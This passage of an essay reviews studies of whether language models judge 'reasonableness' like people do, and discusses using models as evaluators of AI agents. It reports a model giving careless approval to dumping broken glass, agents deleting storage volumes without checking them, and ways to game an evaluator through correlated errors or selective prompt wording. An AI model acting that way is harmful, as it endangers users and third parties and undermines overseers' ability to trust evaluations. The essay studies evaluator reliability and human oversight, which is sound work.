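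In the third study, a company tells a consumer that there are no fees, then charges him $2.99 per payment under a clause in the fine print. All eight models agreed with laypeople that a court would probably enforce the fee, that the consumer had consented to it only partly, and that the fee was unfair. But law-trained participants from Harvard and Yale had put the three ratings in the same order, so the order doesn't show which group's opinion the models were reproducing. Five of the eight models came closer to the laypeople's ratings than to those of the law-trained participants. If chance alone decided which group each model came closer to, five or more would come closer to the laypeople 36 percent of the time.

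Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than how much it matters. That is a serious limit for an evaluator of AI conduct, because in hard cases the factors support different verdicts and the outcome depends on their weights. The limit matters less when someone omits a precaution that is cheap, common and effective, since all three factors then show carelessness.

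Arbel's random assignment stops sessions from coordinating, but the models may still have learned the results of the three human studies, which all came out in 2020 or 2021, before companies trained these models. Arbel concedes that he can't rule this out. Thousands of sessions also aren't equivalent to thousands of people, because extra sessions show more precisely what one model answers, but not whether people would answer the same way. A better test would compare models with unpublished human results.

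### Ten days or ninety

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked for amounts instead of verdicts, using Tobia's thirteen questions and twelve more. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half of them what amount would be reasonable for each question, and the rest what amount would be ideal. They also asked twenty-six models from six companies for the reasonable amount, putting each question to each model twenty times.

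The researchers conclude that the models generally track human judgment, and most of the models' answers fell within the range of people's answers. But the two sets of answers differed detectably on 23 of the 25 questions, and some of the gaps were large.

| Reasonable amount (median) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
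| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Percentage of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15 | 5 |
| Months an employer can bar a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |

Patel and colleagues write that no typical answer from the models was "wildly divergent" from the human one, which is hard to accept when one figure is nine times the other. They also suggest that the models favor governments and corporations, which fits the questions in the table but not others in the study. Compared with people, the models tolerated fewer data breaches at a technology company, smaller cost overruns on a building contract, and a lower fee for a permit to demonstrate in a city park. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the questions to detect such bias.

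A simpler explanation for some of the gaps may be that the models were recalling actual rules. US immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone once a removal order is final. California law presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable, and the models nearly always answered 24 hours. People who don't know these rules have to use their own judgment. If so, the models were answering a legal question when the researchers wanted a lay opinion, which is the problem Arbel tried to prevent. Recalling rules can't explain the gap on the carmaker's safety budget, since no law sets a percentage.

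The models' answers were also usually more alike than people's. Half of the human answers about the price of a demonstration permit were at least $75 away from the median, while most of the models' answers were exactly $50. Patel and colleagues say that in such cases the models treat a legal standard as if it were a rule. The models' answers about detention, however, varied more than people's.

Finally, the researchers compared the models' answers with those of different groups of people. They treated each set of 25 answers as a vector and measured how closely the directions of two vectors matched. The models answered more like men than women, more like white people than others, more like people aged 45 and over than younger people, and more like people with a bachelor's degree than those without.

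These differences were small. The largest was for education, with an average match of 0.706 for people with a degree and 0.687 for people without one. A randomly chosen comparison from the more educated group would be a closer match than one from the less educated group only about 57 percent of the time. The significance tests also relied on thousands of simulated respondents that the researchers had built from about 250 real ones, so they can't show that the differences would reappear with new people. Still, every family of models more closely matched the kind of person critics have long said the reasonable man resembles.

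The study can't show whether newer models do better, because the ones it tested date from 2024 and 2025. In Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), Buccafusco describes the study as the start of research that will "track AI behavior over time". The study also doesn't show the effect of prompting, because every model received the same prompt, which told it to answer without reasoning.

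Other evidence suggests that models' answers depend a good deal on how a question is worded. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes a test of fifteen models on the ordinary meaning of legal language, with each question worded in nine ways. The answers varied with the wording and with the model's family and size, and some models agreed with people only under certain wordings.

### Advice about broken glass

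A model that can predict people's views on carelessness doesn't necessarily give careful advice. In an online forum post, Alex Mark reported a small test of this on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. In each of five scenarios, a user describes a plan and asks what the model thinks. In a second version of each scenario, the user adds that he wants to be guided only by the law of negligence and won't do anything that violates it. Mark ran each version 100 times per model and scored the answers from 1 (advises against the plan) to 5 (approves of it).

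In one scenario, a hobbyist glassblower plans to throw plastic bags of broken glass into the dumpster behind his building. Mark thinks this is plainly careless, because the glass could cut a sanitation worker. Claude's average score was 4.00 when the user didn't mention the law and 1.00 when the user did. GPT-5.2 advised against the plan in both cases. Across all models and scenarios, mentioning negligence lowered the score by 0.58 points.

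Claude evidently knew enough to see the danger but didn't use that knowledge until the user brought up the law, which a court would call careless in a human adviser.

A lower score isn't always better, however. Mentioning negligence made Gemini always advise against throwing a football to a child in the stands after a game, a plan Mark thought mostly acceptable. But Grok 4 largely approved of a user's plan to nail new shingles over a friend's leaking roof even when asked about negligence, which Mark considers bad legal advice.

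The test is limited to five scenarios under US law, and it judges what models say about a user's plan, not what they do as agents. The second prompt may also have made the models more cautious by showing that the user was worried about breaking the law. Mark told a commenter that he hadn't thought about sycophancy and would include it in a larger follow-up. He also graded only sample answers himself and had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models tested, score the rest, including some of its own.

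### What averaging hides

Suppose 55 out of 100 people approve of something an agent did and 45 object. An evaluator that returns the majority view will approve every time, and the developer can't tell this case from one where 99 approve. If the evaluator reported the split, the developer could have the agent ask its user before doing such things.

The people who object may also know something the majority doesn't. If a shop's chatbot recommends a non-stick pan to a bird owner, most raters will see nothing wrong, but the few who keep parrots will rightly object, because an overheated non-stick coating gives off fumes that can kill birds. Jurors have to deliberate, so a parrot owner on a jury can explain this to the others. When separate ratings are simply averaged, nobody hears her reason, and her objection barely changes the result.

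Running one model many times doesn't recreate a jury, because the sessions tend to miss the same things. Suppose each of eleven people has a 70 percent chance of noticing that a deletion was careless. If they judge independently, a majority will notice about 92 percent of the time. If eleven sessions of one model each have the same 70 percent chance but always agree, a majority will notice only 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single session, even though their agreement would look like strong evidence.

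Personas are supposed to restore some of the variety. Arbel recommends using them to look for minority views, but warns that they become less reliable as the group gets narrower and can reproduce stereotypes. He also wants lawyers and officials to keep talking to the real communities.

### Models as judges of other models

When a developer uses one model to judge another, both may make the same errors in judgment. If both treat an informed guess as a normal step in fixing a login problem, the evaluator won't flag the agent's guess as wrong. Using another company's model as the evaluator helps only partly, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

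In Arbel's first study, the models reacted to common practice about twice as strongly as people did. An evaluator that learns that 90 percent of coding agents delete files without checking their contents may therefore excuse the next agent for doing so. The agents' own behavior would then determine the standard they are judged by. A developer can reduce this risk by leaving such figures out of the evaluator's instructions, though a model may already have learned them in training.

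A model also reflects what was normal when it was trained. Arbel sees this as a defect, because an old model keeps reflecting past majorities after public attitudes change. It is partly an advantage for judging AI, since careless agents can't gradually lower the standard of an evaluator that never updates. But a developer will eventually have to replace the evaluator, and the new one will have been trained on text that includes a great deal of AI output.

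A model is safer to rely on when it answers narrow questions under a standard that people have set. For example, it can read an agent's record and report whether the agent checked what was on a storage volume before deleting it, and people can confirm the answer in the record. People should decide in advance, for common situations, whether an agent ought to make such a check. Separating the two questions would also let the developer see whether a wrong verdict came from a misread record or a bad rule.

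### Keeping people in charge of the standard

Developers can check an evaluator by giving a random sample of its cases to panels of people who haven't seen its verdicts. Checking 400 cases would be affordable if each took an hour of people's time in total. If the panels disagreed with the evaluator in 5 percent of those cases, the rate across all its cases would probably be between about 3 and 7 percent. Developers should also give some cases to two separate panels, because people disagree with each other, and an evaluator can't be expected to agree with a panel more often than another panel does.

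A random sample can easily miss rare but catastrophic errors. If the evaluator approves a catastrophic act once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 400 has only about a 4 percent chance of including such an error. People therefore need to review more of the cases where a mistake would do serious harm. The panels also have to be new each time, and the developer should keep their answers out of the evaluator's training data until after the comparison, so that the evaluator can't pass by repeating memorized answers.

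Publishing the prompts would help outsiders find mistakes. Arbel wants any court that uses simulated people to disclose the model, the prompt and the personas, so that the other side can try alternatives. But someone could still try many prompts and publish only the one that gave the result they wanted. If each of nine wordings independently has a 20 percent chance of giving the verdict a developer wants, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. The developer should have to choose the wording before seeing any results, or report the results of every wording it tried.

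People affected by a verdict also need a way to appeal to human judges, as Rane argued. The judges should review the conduct without knowing what the model decided, and their decision should replace the model's. If several appeals succeed for the same reason, people should reconsider the written standard as well as the individual verdicts.

Appeals can't replace the random samples, because people appeal only when they know something has gone wrong. If an agent deletes a volume without checking its contents and the volume happens to be empty, nobody will appeal, and the agent may later do the same to a volume that holds data.
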